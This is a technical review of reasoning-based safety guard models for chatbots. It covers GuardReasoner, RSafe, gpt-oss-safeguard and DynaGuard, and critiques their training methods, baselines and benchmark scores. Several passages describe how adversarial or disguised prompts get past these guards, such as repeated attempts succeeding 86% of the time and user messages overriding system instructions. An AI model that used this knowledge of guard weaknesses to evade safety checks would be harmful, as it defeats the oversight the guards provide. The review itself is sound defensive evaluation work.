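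The size of the gain from rationales depends a lot on the comparison. At 8 billion parameters, the guard trained with rationales scores almost 16 points higher than the guard trained on the same four datasets with only labels. But that label-only guard is strangely weak, scoring 11 points lower than a label-only guard trained on the WildGuard data alone. Most of that gap comes from its F1 on refusals, which is 56.57 rather than 87.65. Extra data shouldn't cause such a drop in a well-trained classifier. The added datasets may have labelled refusals differently or not at all.

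A stricter test takes the better of the two label-only scores on each task. By that standard, rationales improved the largest model by 6.1 points on harmful prompts, 0.3 on harmful responses and 2.0 on refusals. On refusals, the two smaller models did slightly worse with rationales than without. The test is harsh because no single label-only guard achieved all of those scores, but it suggests the 16-point gap is due mostly to a fault in the baseline.

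WildGuard gives further reason to think so. Rao and colleagues trained this single-pass guard on the same WildGuard data. In Liu and colleagues' own results, it averages 81.96, 3 points more than their label-only 8-billion-parameter model trained on that data. The two guards start from different base models, so this comparison is also imperfect.

Even a perfect baseline wouldn't show whether a guard's gains come from GPT-4o's reasoning or its knowledge, because the rationales contain both. For example, the step "this phrase is slang for a drug" teaches the guard a fact that a label alone doesn't. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, which held the base model fixed, found no measurable gain in accuracy from written reasoning.

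### GuardReasoner on 13 benchmarks

The full evaluation covers six test sets of prompts, five of responses and two of refusals. Within each task, Liu and colleagues weighted the F1 scores by the size of the test set.

| Model | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-8B | 81.09 | 81.22 | 89.96 | 84.09 |
| WildGuard-7B | 77.99 | 77.95 | 89.94 | 81.96 |
| GuardReasoner-1B | 77.68 | 79.06 | 88.51 | 81.75 |
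| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.66 | 77.04 | 90.13 | 79.94 |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 78.00 | 74.45 | 83.41 | 78.62 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.47 | 64.97 | 56.32 | 63.25 |

The smallest GuardReasoner nearly matches WildGuard with about a seventh of the parameters. The largest beats GPT-4o, its teacher, by 5.47 points (the paper's abstract says 5.74), partly because GuardReasoner also learned from human labels on data that resemble several of the test sets. General-purpose models were also at a disadvantage because they often declined to process the test inputs, and Liu and colleagues counted each such case as a verdict of "harmful" or "refusal". GPT-4o without step-by-step instructions declined in 37% of cases.

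Part of GuardReasoner-8B's 20.84-point lead over Llama Guard 3 comes from the refusal task, because Llama Guard has no label for refusals. On the two harm tasks alone, the lead is about 14 points.

WildGuard is the more informative comparison, and GuardReasoner's 3.1-point lead over it on harmful prompts comes entirely from one test set. ToxicChat supplies 2,853 of the 6,987 test prompts, and GuardReasoner scores 78.79 on it against WildGuard's 70.80. Without ToxicChat, the weighted averages are 82.7 for GuardReasoner and 83.0 for WildGuard across the other five sets. GuardReasoner was trained on other ToxicChat examples, while Rao and colleagues don't list ToxicChat among WildGuard's sources. Liu and colleagues take the ToxicChat result as a sign of robustness to adversarial prompts, but familiarity with the dataset could explain it just as well. On the WildGuard test prompts, many of which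 are adversarial, GuardReasoner scores 89.17 and WildGuard 88.90.

Liu and colleagues also argue that rationales help people find mistakes in the test labels. They asked three annotators to relabel cases in which GuardReasoner disagreed with the original label, after showing them its verdict and rationale. With the corrected labels, GuardReasoner-8B's average rose from 84.09 to 90.98. Some of the original labels were surely wrong, but this procedure favours GuardReasoner, because the annotators saw its argument before they decided and never reviewed cases where it and the original label were both wrong. On harmful prompts, the corrections raised GuardReasoner-8B's score by 8.8 points and GPT-4o's by 3.3. Liu and colleagues concede that agreement with a rationale is only a crude proxy for how well it explains the verdict.

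The scores seem reproducible. *RealGuard* (2026), from another group, reports averages of 81.67, 82.52 and 83.95 for the three sizes, all within 0.15 points of the original figures. The two papers differ much more on speed. Liu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per query for the largest model, compared with 14 for the label-only version, while *RealGuard* reports 792. Liu and colleagues may have divided the total time for many queries processed in parallel by the number of queries, which is a poor measure of how long one user waits.

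### RSafe's prompt and rewards

RSafe begins with a general-purpose chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and a prompt that contains the policy. The policy lists only the headings of 18 categories of unsafe content, from violence and weapons to misinformation and espionage. The prompt tells the model to reason step by step between two tags and then put "safe" or "unsafe" in a box.

Zheng and colleagues write the process as two functions, where $S$ is the policy, $x$ the input, $r$ the rationale and $y$ the verdict:

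$$r = G_{\text{reason}}(S, x), \qquad y = G_{\text{decision}}(r)$$

A single model writes both the rationale and the verdict, with the input still in its context, so the verdict could depend on the input directly and not on the rationale. This notation omits that possibility because it makes the verdict depend only on the rationale.

An untrained Qwen model can already follow this prompt to some extent. Training strengthens the behaviour by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned high rewards. RSafe's reward has two parts. The format reward, $fmt$, is 1 if the output contains a marked rationale followed by one final answer, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy reward, $acc$, is 1 if the format is right and the verdict matches the label, and 0 otherwise. The total is a weighted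 sum:

$$\rho = \alpha \cdot fmt + (1 - \alpha) \cdot acc$$

Zheng and colleagues don't give the value of $\alpha$, which here is the weight of the format reward. They require only that it be positive, but it must also be below 1. Otherwise, the reward for a correct verdict would be no higher than for an incorrect one.

A program can compute both rewards by checking the text against a template and a label. Nobody has to write or grade a rationale, so RSafe needs much less preparation than GuardReasoner. Zheng and colleagues used about 10,000 public examples, taking equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones from each source. To discourage false alarms, they included prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

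### One update by group-relative policy optimisation

The training procedure needs something to compare each reward with. If the guard nearly always earns a reward of 1 on an example, another 1 is no reason to change the guard. Older methods train a second model, called a critic, to predict the expected reward. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 in work on mathematical reasoning, uses no critic. It has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group's average. *InvThink* (2025), which uses GRPO to make chat models safer, contrasts it with DPO, which can learn only from pairs of one chosen and one rejected answer.

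RSafe produces four outputs, called rollouts, for each training example. The question about downloading Netflix shows without paying, for instance, is labelled "unsafe". In a hypothetical case with a format weight of 0.1, two rollouts follow the format and answer "unsafe", and a third follows the format but answers "safe". The fourth answers "unsafe" without marking off its reasoning, so it gets no reward despite the correct verdict.

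| Rollout | Format | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | unsafe | 1.0 | 0.475 |
| 2 | right | unsafe | 1.0 | 0.475 |
| 3 | right | safe | 0.1 | −0.425 |
| 4 | wrong | unsafe | 0 | −0.525 |

The mean reward is $(1 + 1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.525$. The advantage of each rollout is its reward minus this mean:

$$A_i = \rho_i - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_j$$

where $M$ is the number of rollouts. The training procedure then adjusts the guard's weights to increase

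$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} A_i \log G_\theta(r_i, y_i \mid x)\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(G_\theta \,\|\, G_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The update makes rollouts 1 and 2 more likely and rollouts 3 and 4 less likely, in proportion to their advantages. The last term is a penalty that grows as the guard's output probabilities move away from those of a frozen reference model. This penalty keeps the guard from producing strange text that happens to earn rewards.

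The format weight affects what the guard learns. With a weight of 0.5 instead of 0.1, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, and rollout 3's advantage would be only −0.125. The guard would then learn quickly to use the tags and more slowly to flag piracy.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If rollout 1 contains a false statement about copyright law and still ends in "unsafe", the update makes that statement more likely too. GRPO relies on averaging over many examples to correct this. Reasoning that tends to produce wrong verdicts should become less likely, but reasoning that doesn't affect the verdict can survive.

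When every rollout in a group earns the same reward, the advantages are all zero and the guard learns nothing from that group. If the guard gets an example right 90% of the time, always in the correct format, all four rollouts agree about 66% of the time. If it gets the example right 50% of the time, they agree only 12.5% of the time. GRPO thus selects examples near the decision boundary automatically, whereas Liu and colleagues had to search for them. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), which applies GRPO to mathematical proofs, updates only on samples with a nonzero advantage.

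*Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning models, gives the standard advantage as the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. RSafe omits the division. In the Netflix example, the standard deviation is 0.476, so dividing by it would multiply each advantage by 2.1. If three rollouts earned 1 and the fourth earned 0.1, the standard deviation would be 0.390 and the multiplier 2.6. The standard formula therefore gives extra weight to examples on which the guard is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, while RSafe learns relatively more from evenly split groups.

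### RSafe with and without reasoning

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe and two variants, one without reinforcement learning and one without reasoning, on three sets of prompts and three sets of responses. They report F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Test set | RSafe | Without reasoning | Without reinforcement learning | GuardReasoner-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.728 | 0.652 | 0.668 | 0.708 |
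| OpenAI Moderation | 0.764 | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.718 |
| Aegis | 0.849 | 0.815 | 0.819 | 0.835 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.921 | 0.846 | 0.840 | 0.917 |
| BeaverTails | 0.832 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.873 |
| XSTest | 0.816 | 0.474 | 0.374 | 0.875 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

RSafe matches GuardReasoner on average with less than a tenth of the training examples and no rationales from GPT-4o, which is the paper's best evidence for rewarding a guard's verdicts. The GuardReasoner scores in the RSafe paper are not comparable with those Liu and colleagues reported, because the two papers used different selections from some datasets. For SafeRLHF, one used 16,422 examples and the other 2,000.

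Removing reasoning lowered F1 on five of the six sets but raised it on OpenAI Moderation, from 0.764 to 0.780. Accuracy on that set also rose, from 0.817 to 0.840. Neither OpenAI Moderation nor XSTest is in the list of RSafe's training sources, yet reasoning helped most on XSTest, so it doesn't seem to hurt on unfamiliar data in general. XSTest includes harmless prompts that look harmful, and reasoning may help most with these. The set accounts for more than half of the average difference between RSafe and the version without reasoning.

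Zheng and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reinforcement learning are both essential, but this is hard to assess because they do not describe how they built the version without reasoning. It scores about the same as the version without reinforcement learning, so either training on verdicts alone taught it almost nothing or it received little training. GRPO might be the reason, because a model that outputs one word will often give the same word four times, in which case the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from that group. A fairer comparison would use a single-pass guard trained on the same 10,000 examples by supervised fine-tuning, the usual method for such guards.

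### Imitation, rewards or both

Later developers have often combined the two methods. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) describes a guard trained first by supervised fine-tuning on written explanations and then with GRPO. Before GRPO, the guard's explanations did not consistently support correct verdicts and may even have distracted from them. GRPO helped most when the guard wrote its explanation first. It gave no decisive advantage when the verdict came first, the order the developers wanted for speed. These results suggest that imitation can teach a guard to write plausible rationales that don't help it decide. GuardReasoner's supervised loss carries the same risk.

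*ProGuard* (2025) compares three ways to train a guard that checks images as well as text: reinforcement learning alone, reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning on a base model that could already reason. Each was more accurate on some measures and less accurate on others. Their rationales differed more in length, averaging 52 tokens with reinforcement learning alone, 66 with the reasoning base model, and 114 with supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning leads to longer rationales because the guard learns to imitate a teacher and picks up its wordiness.

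*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a later guard in the GuardReasoner line that also handles images, video and audio, uses GRPO too. Its reward encourages short rationales only when the verdict is fully correct, so that the guard can still reason at length about cases it gets wrong. *AdaGuard* uses GRPO to train a guard to decide whether to write a rationale at all.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning without imitation can only reward reasoning that the base model sometimes produces. If Qwen never recognises a certain trick, no rollout earns a reward for recognising it, and the group of rollouts provides no training signal. Training on GPT-4o's rationales could supply the missing step.

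### RSafe on the WildGuard test set

Zheng and colleagues tested RSafe on 1,689 prompts from the WildGuard test set, which they had kept out of RSafe's training. Of these, 788 are adversarial and 901 are direct.

| Guard | Overall F1 | Adversarial F1 | Direct F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 0.482 | 0.314 | 0.595 |
| Llama Guard, 8B | 0.772 | 0.609 | 0.872 |
| RSafe | 0.772 | 0.668 | 0.845 |
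| RSafe, given the test's own categories | 0.823 | 0.717 | 0.899 |

With its default policy, RSafe beat Llama Guard on adversarial prompts, lost to it on direct ones and tied overall. Zheng and colleagues present this as superior generalisation, but a reader who cares about both kinds of prompt might consider the two guards equally good.

F1 hides how many attacks got through. The paper also gives accuracy and the number of harmful prompts, and these are enough to work out the number of harmful prompts caught. If $e$ is the total number of errors, then

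$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + e} \quad\Rightarrow\quad TP = \frac{F_1\, e}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful prompts that the guard flags. On the adversarial prompts RSafe's accuracy is 0.779, so $e$ is about 174 and $TP$ about 175. The same calculation for the other guards gives these approximate results:

| Guard | Harmful adversarial prompts caught, of 337 | Harmless adversarial prompts flagged, of 451 |
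|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, 8B | 159 (47%) | 26 (6%) |
| RSafe | 175 (52%) | 12 (3%) |
| RSafe, given the test's own categories | 209 (62%) | 36 (8%) |

RSafe caught about 16 more of the 337 harmful prompts than Llama Guard and raised fewer false alarms, but it still missed nearly half of them. With so few prompts, the difference could be partly chance, and Zheng and colleagues give no margins of error. They also compare the guards at only one threshold each. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a small encoder kept far more recall than a reasoning guard at a strict false-positive rate.

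RSafe did better, without retraining, when Zheng and colleagues replaced its 18 categories with those of the test set. They attribute the gain to relevant categories missing from the default policy, citing a request for Superman's home address and a request for quotations denying climate change. But the default policy already lists privacy and misinformation. More likely, the new categories helped because they matched the rule the annotators had used to label the prompts.

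Zheng and colleagues treat the Superman request as a privacy violation, but Rao and colleagues list "fictional privacy" among the types of harmless prompt they included because they resemble harmful ones. In the printed output, default RSafe finds no violation of any category in its rationale, then gives the verdict "unsafe". The verdict may be a misprint, since the discussion describes the case as one that default RSafe missed. If it isn't, RSafe contradicted its own rationale.

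Llama Guard also takes its categories from the prompt, but the comparison doesn't include Llama Guard run with the test's categories. The 0.717 result is therefore evidence that a matching policy helps RSafe, but not that RSafe uses one better than a single-pass guard would.

The experiment also can't show that reasoning caused the lead on adversarial prompts. Zheng and colleagues tested the versions without reasoning and without reinforcement learning only on the six ordinary test sets, so the lead could come from the Qwen base model, the training data or the longer list of categories. The test also omits GuardReasoner, the only other reasoning guard in the paper. That is reasonable, because GuardReasoner was trained on WildGuard data and the prompts would not be new to it, but it leaves RSafe as the only reasoning guard with a result.

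The adversarial prompts are also a static attack set. Rao and colleagues put it together in 2024, before RSafe existed, using tactics collected from real conversations. RSafe's recall of 52% is for a single attempt. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried three times would get past RSafe at least once 86% of the time, even without learning from the failures.

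## Guards that read a policy at run time

A guard that reads a policy checks whether a text breaks the rules in its prompt, rather than whether the text resembles the harms in its training data. The correct label $f(x, S)$ therefore depends on both the text $x$ and the policy $S$, so the same text can be safe for one operator and unsafe for another. For example, when RSafe's input listed the test's own categories, it caught more harmful prompts without being retrained.

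Adding a policy to the prompt doesn't guarantee that a guard will follow it. If every training example comes with the same policy, the policy text doesn't help predict the label, and the guard can reach a low training loss while ignoring the policy. *SingGuard* (Ant Group's SingGuard Team, 2026), which describes a guard for text and images, addresses this by pairing the same content with several policies. The team widened a rule, narrowed it or added an exemption, then recomputed the label, so that some unsafe examples became safe and some safe ones became unsafe.

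### One request under two policies

Suppose two operators' chatbots are each asked, "How can I train myself to hold my breath for three minutes?" The first operator runs an app for teenagers and uses the sample policy on dangerous activities in OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*. That policy forbids instructions or preparation steps for activities that could injure or suffocate a teenager who tried them. The second operator is a freediving school. Its policy, invented for this example, forbids help with training in water without a supervisor and allows all other questions about technique.

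| Step | Teen app | Diving school |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy cover the activity? | Yes, it could cause suffocation | Yes, it is breath-hold training |
| Does the user ask for something forbidden? | Yes, instructions | No, the user doesn't mention water or training alone |
| Does an exception apply? | No, this isn't news, criticism or safety advice | Not needed |
| Verdict | Unsafe | Safe |

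A guard with one fixed policy would give both operators the same verdict and be wrong for one of them. If the user added "alone in my pool", the diving school's verdict would also become "unsafe". The teen app's verdict is debatable because the user may be on a school swimming team, but the operator can fix that by adding an exception for supervised sport.

### NVIDIA's study of reasoning and custom policies

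In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien of NVIDIA compared guards trained with and without rationales on the same data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on two public safety datasets, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, wrote the rationales after being shown the correct labels, much as GPT-4o did for GuardReasoner. The researchers read 100 of these rationales, found repetition, overthinking and explicit references to the given labels, and built filters to remove these faults.

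They tested the guards on ordinary safety benchmarks and on two sets of custom policies. DynaGuardrail has policies on general safety, financial advice, tax advice and prompt injection. (The paper's tables call it "Dynaguard", but it has nothing to do with the guard of that name.) CoSApien has five settings, such as game development and film, in which the policy may allow slurs or graphic descriptions that an ordinary safety policy forbids. The scores here are F1 out of 100 for guards trained on WildGuardMix:

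| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary safety | DynaGuardrail | CoSApien | All custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard training | 77.4 | 74.6 | 82.2 | 78.8 |
| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 |
| Rationales, all data | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| Rationales, 5,000 examples | 84.2 | 87.9 | 86.2 | 87.1 |
| Rationales, 500 examples | 82.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 86.4 |
| One-sentence rationales | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 | 85.4 |
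| Both modes, reasoning off | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 | 85.5 |
| Both modes, reasoning on | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.8 |

Having the policy as an input seems to matter more than reasoning about it. WildGuard, whose prompt has no place for a policy, scored 68.8 on the custom policies. The label-only Llama guard, trained on the same dataset, scored 84.5, almost 16 points more, though part of that gap may come from its different base model. Rationales added another 3.3 points.

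Those 3.3 points come from CoSApien. On DynaGuardrail, the paper's summary gives the label-only guard a score of 87.1, but its scores for the four policies average 88.5, which would put that guard about a point ahead of the reasoning guard. On CoSApien, the reasoning guard gained 14.5 points in the game setting and 9.7 in the book-publishing one. Reasoning may therefore help most when a policy permits something that the training data labelled as harmful. But the CoSApien scores are noisy. The reasoning guard's average had a standard deviation of 2 points across four runs on the same prompts.

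The result is also weaker on a second base model, Gemma 3 4B. Rationales raised its custom-policy average only from 83.1 to 83.4 and lowered its score on the tax-advice policy from 87.4 to 74.5. Sreedhar and colleagues write that the trends from Llama persist, particularly on custom policies, but in their Gemma results rationales help more on ordinary safety tests (2.3 points) than on custom policies (0.3 points).

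#### How many examples the guards needed

Sreedhar and colleagues trained reasoning guards on random subsets of the data, four of each size. Average F1 on the ordinary safety tests rose from 74.6 with 500 examples to 78.0 with 1,000, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000. More data added almost nothing. Five thousand examples are about 6% of the 86,759 that Liu and colleagues took from the same dataset for GuardReasoner.

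The 500-example guard in the table scored much better than 74.6 because it trained on each example 50 times instead of the usual five. Counting repeats, it saw 25,000 examples, as many as a guard that trains on 5,000 examples five times each. Much of the shortfall at 500 examples therefore came from too little training rather than too little data.

The paper concludes that reasoning guards need far fewer training examples than guards without reasoning. But it doesn't report results for a label-only guard trained on 500 or 5,000 examples. That guard's performance might level off just as early, since Llama could already do much of the task before any guard training.

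#### Shorter rationales and a switch for reasoning

The original rationales averaged 15 sentences and about 300 tokens. The researchers had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite them with limits ranging from one to ten sentences, then trained a new guard on each version. Guards trained on one-sentence rationales, about 15 tokens long, matched those trained on the full rationales on ordinary safety tests. On custom policies, the one-sentence Llama guard scored 2.4 points lower than the full-rationale guard, losing most of the gain from reasoning. The one-sentence Gemma guard scored slightly higher than its full-rationale counterpart, at 84.0 against 83.4.

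A label-only guard took 0.019 seconds per input on eight A100 processors. One-sentence rationales increased that time by 35%, and full rationales increased it by 171%, to about 0.05 seconds. These are averages over inputs processed in batches, so a single user would probably wait longer.

Half the training examples for the two-mode guard had rationales and half had only labels, with a marker in the prompt to select the mode. Switching reasoning off made no difference on ordinary tests but lowered the score by 1.3 points on custom policies. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest leaving it off while the policy stays the same as in training and turning it on for new policies.

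More varied rules in the training data also helped. Adding 1,080 conversations, each with instructions on which topics a chatbot may discuss, raised the custom-policy score of the 5,000-example guard from 87.1 to 89.3, a gain almost as large as the one from rationales. Reinforcement learning on difficult examples, however, lowered the average on ordinary tests by 1.1%.

### gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, with about 120 and 20 billion parameters. The operator puts the policy in the system message and the text to classify in the user message. The operator also chooses low, medium or high reasoning effort and specifies the output, which can be a single digit or a verdict with the rule and a short explanation. The policy can cover topics other than safety. OpenAI's examples are a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a shopping site that wants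 to find fake reviews.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives scores on three tests. In the first, the model receives several policies at once and earns credit only if its labels are right for all of them.

| Model | Several policies, all correct | OpenAI Moderation, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9 | 79.3 |
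| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal guard) | 52.2% | 82.8 | 81.3 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4 | 76.7 |

A score of 46.3% looks poor partly because a guard gets credit only when it judges every policy correctly. If a test used five policies and errors were independent, a guard that judged each policy correctly 86% of the time would get all five right about 47% of the time. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the true accuracy per policy is unknown. Training the model to apply policies clearly helped, since gpt-oss-120b, the model it started from, scored almost 14 points lower.

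None of the three tests shows how well the model applies a policy written outside OpenAI. The first uses OpenAI's policies and labels, and OpenAI doesn't report whether those policies were new to the model. The second applies OpenAI's policies to OpenAI's dataset, so the labels should match those policies unusually well.

OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also says that reasoning takes enough time and computing power that it uses smaller classifiers to decide which content needs reasoning. The approach therefore suits new harms with few labelled examples, especially when a slow verdict is acceptable.

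### DynaGuard

A developer can also train a guard on thousands of different policies so that it learns to follow unfamiliar ones. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) did this at the University of Maryland with the bank Capital One. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, such as "Do not give discounts", used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot kept or broke the rules. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, and a conversation counted as a violation if the chatbot had broken any rule.

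The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations based on scenarios that people wrote, and none of its rules appear in the training data. These F1 scores compare guards with reasoning on and off:

| Guard | Six safety benchmarks | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning on | 81.1 | 73.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, reasoning off | 79.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| GuardReasoner-8B, reasoning on | 81.5 | 22.0 |
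| GuardReasoner-8B, reasoning off | 75.1 | 51.1 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |

GuardReasoner had the best average on familiar harms, yet it failed on new rules and did far worse with reasoning than without. This is plausibly because it was trained to look for harm, so its rationales focus on harm even when the violation is harmless, such as a chatbot breaking a rule about discounts.

Another experiment separates the effect of reasoning from the effect of training on varied policies. Hoover and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on DynaBench's training data alone. Training on labels only raised its F1 on the test rules from 26.7 to 75.9. Adding rationales and reinforcement learning gave 75.4, so reasoning didn't improve performance on new rules of the kind it had trained on. On WildGuard's safety test, which was less similar to the training data, the version trained with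 reasoning scored 68.0 and the label-only version 53.2. Reasoning may have helped the guard generalize, though the reinforcement learning was also extra training. The same base model trained with reasoning on safety data alone scored 33.3 on DynaBench.

DynaGuard still fails on some kinds of rule. The 8-billion-parameter version was wrong on 73% of cases that needed factual knowledge, 61% of cases with multi-clause rules and 53% of cases that involved counting, but only 1.4% of cases with industry-specific rules.

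### Comparisons from 2026

Pham and colleagues tested their guard, UniGuard, and several others on DynaBench and on PolicyGuardBench, where the task is to judge whether an agent's actions break a stated policy.

| Guard | DynaBench, F1 | PolicyGuardBench, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.9 | 81.8 |
| DynaGuard-4B | 75.5 | 59.3 |
| UniGuard-0.6B | 74.9 | 64.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.2 | 59.5 |

DynaGuard's large lead over Llama Guard disappears on PolicyGuardBench, so its learned ability to apply new rules to conversations didn't carry over to records of agents' actions. UniGuard nearly matches DynaGuard on DynaBench, although it is much smaller and outputs a label without a rationale.

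In *SingGuard*'s tests with changing rules, the guard's slow mode, which checks the policy rule by rule, was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for the untrained base model. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of training on varied policies. Neither paper tested gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Missing rules, vague rules and long policies

A policy-reading guard depends on someone foreseeing the harm. Hoover and colleagues mention Air Canada, which had to honour a refund its chatbot mistakenly offered. A rule against promising refunds might have prevented this, but the airline would have had to anticipate the problem. SingGuard's developers acknowledge that the guard may label a risk "safe" if the active policy omits it.

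A broad default policy and fast policy updates both help with harms that someone has noticed. SingGuard has a built-in list of more than 80 types of risk, which operators can extend. OpenAI can change the policy for its internal guard in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier, and it often launches a model with strict rules and relaxes them later. Neither approach helps with the first case of a harm that nobody has thought of, unless a broad rule happens to cover it.

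Broad rules tend to be vague, so the guard has to choose between interpretations. OpenAI advises operators to avoid words such as "generally" and "usually", include borderline examples, state which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, and send ambiguous cases to a person. Benchmark results are little guide to how well this advice works, because benchmark developers try to avoid vague rules, and a real operator's policy will usually be less clear. For example, Hoover and colleagues removed ambiguous rules from DynaBench's training data, and their annotators agreed on all 25 test cases that they checked together.

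Long policies slow a guard down and can also lower its accuracy. Suppose a guard wrongly reports a violation of any given rule 1% of the time, and these errors are independent. It will then pass 90% of harmless texts under a ten-rule policy but only 40% under a policy with 91 rules, the longest in DynaBench. OpenAI's early testing suggests that gpt-oss-safeguard works best with policies of 400 to 600 tokens, although it can give reasonable results at about 10,000. OpenAI also found a small but meaningful loss of accuracy when a prompt contains several policies.

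Training can help a guard handle longer policies. Without this training, Qwen3-8B fell below 50% accuracy on policies with about 31 rules, while DynaGuard-8B stayed above 50% up to 91 rules. SingGuard can check many rules in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce computation by as much, because the guard still has to process every rule.

### New rules and disguised requests

When an operator writes a new rule, the policy $S$ changes, but the request $x$ can stay in plain language, and the guard's prompt contains everything it needs. When a user disguises a request, the policy and the correct verdict stay the same, but the user words the request to hide what it is. In the breath-holding example, the diving school's policy is a new rule for a guard trained on general harms. If a teenager hides the same question inside another task, the guard has to recognise it under a rule it already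 has.

Most of the evidence here concerns new rules. DynaBench includes users who try to trick the chatbot, but the guard checks whether the chatbot broke a rule, and the users didn't write their messages to fool the guard. One of NVIDIA's custom policies prohibits prompt injection, which is closer to a disguised attack. On that policy, rationales lowered F1 from 92.0 to 89.0 with Llama but raised it from 82.6 to 91.6 with Gemma. The prompts in that test were also fixed in advance.

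OpenAI's jailbreak tests of gpt-oss-safeguard measured whether the model would produce forbidden content as a chatbot, not whether jailbreaks could change its verdicts as a guard. OpenAI considers robustness less important for this model because it recommends the model only for internal use, but an internal guard still has to process text from outside users. In a test where a user's message tried to override the system message, the larger model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, each less often than the model it was built from. This was also a chat test, so it is only indirect evidence about a guard that reads its policy in the system message and the suspect text in the user message.

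## Whether the reasoning itself improves the verdict

GuardReasoner-8B averages almost 21 points more than Llama Guard 3 on the benchmarks GuardReasoner's developers used. Both are Llama models with 8 billion parameters, but besides reasoning, GuardReasoner had different training data, a label for refusals, and facts from GPT-4o's rationales. Any of these could raise the score of a guard that never writes a rationale, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Most comparisons between a new reasoning guard and an older single-pass one have this problem, and often the base model and its size change too.

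To isolate the effect of reasoning, a researcher has to train two copies of the same model on the same examples, one to write a rationale before its verdict and the other to output only the verdict. Few papers report this comparison, and Zheng and colleagues don't describe how they built the version of RSafe that doesn't reason.

### A comparison of finished guards

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis published *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* in June 2026 in partnership with NVIDIA. It ran 7,232 prompts from the WildGuard test set, ToxicChat and XSTest through many current guards, including specialised models, OpenAI's moderation service and two general-purpose gpt-oss models. NVIDIA makes several of these guards, but Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. It calls the comparison exploratory.

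The guards differ in everything that a controlled test would hold fixed, including their instructions. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard used their built-in templates, while gpt-oss-safeguard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma received policies that Artificial Analysis wrote. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard has definitions, exceptions and six worked examples. ShieldGemma got a two-sentence guideline that covers more kinds of harm than the model's four advertised categories. A difference in performance between these two guards could come from the policies alone.

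Artificial Analysis also ran a few guards with reasoning on and off, including NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 8B. This is closer to a controlled test because the weights stay the same. But a guard with reasoning off may still have learned from rationales in training, so the comparison doesn't measure how well it would do if trained on labels alone.

### The same examples with the rationales removed

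*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, a June 2026 preprint by Dongbin Na, reports a controlled experiment on 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner's training data. Na trained one version of each model to write the rationale and then the labels, and another to write only the labels. Both versions made one pass over the same examples, with the same optimiser and learning schedule.

| Base model | Parameters | Rationale, then labels | Labels only |
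|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (LeanGuard) | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

The scores are F1, averaged over GuardReasoner's three tasks and over three training runs. ModernBERT is an encoder, so it has no reasoning version.

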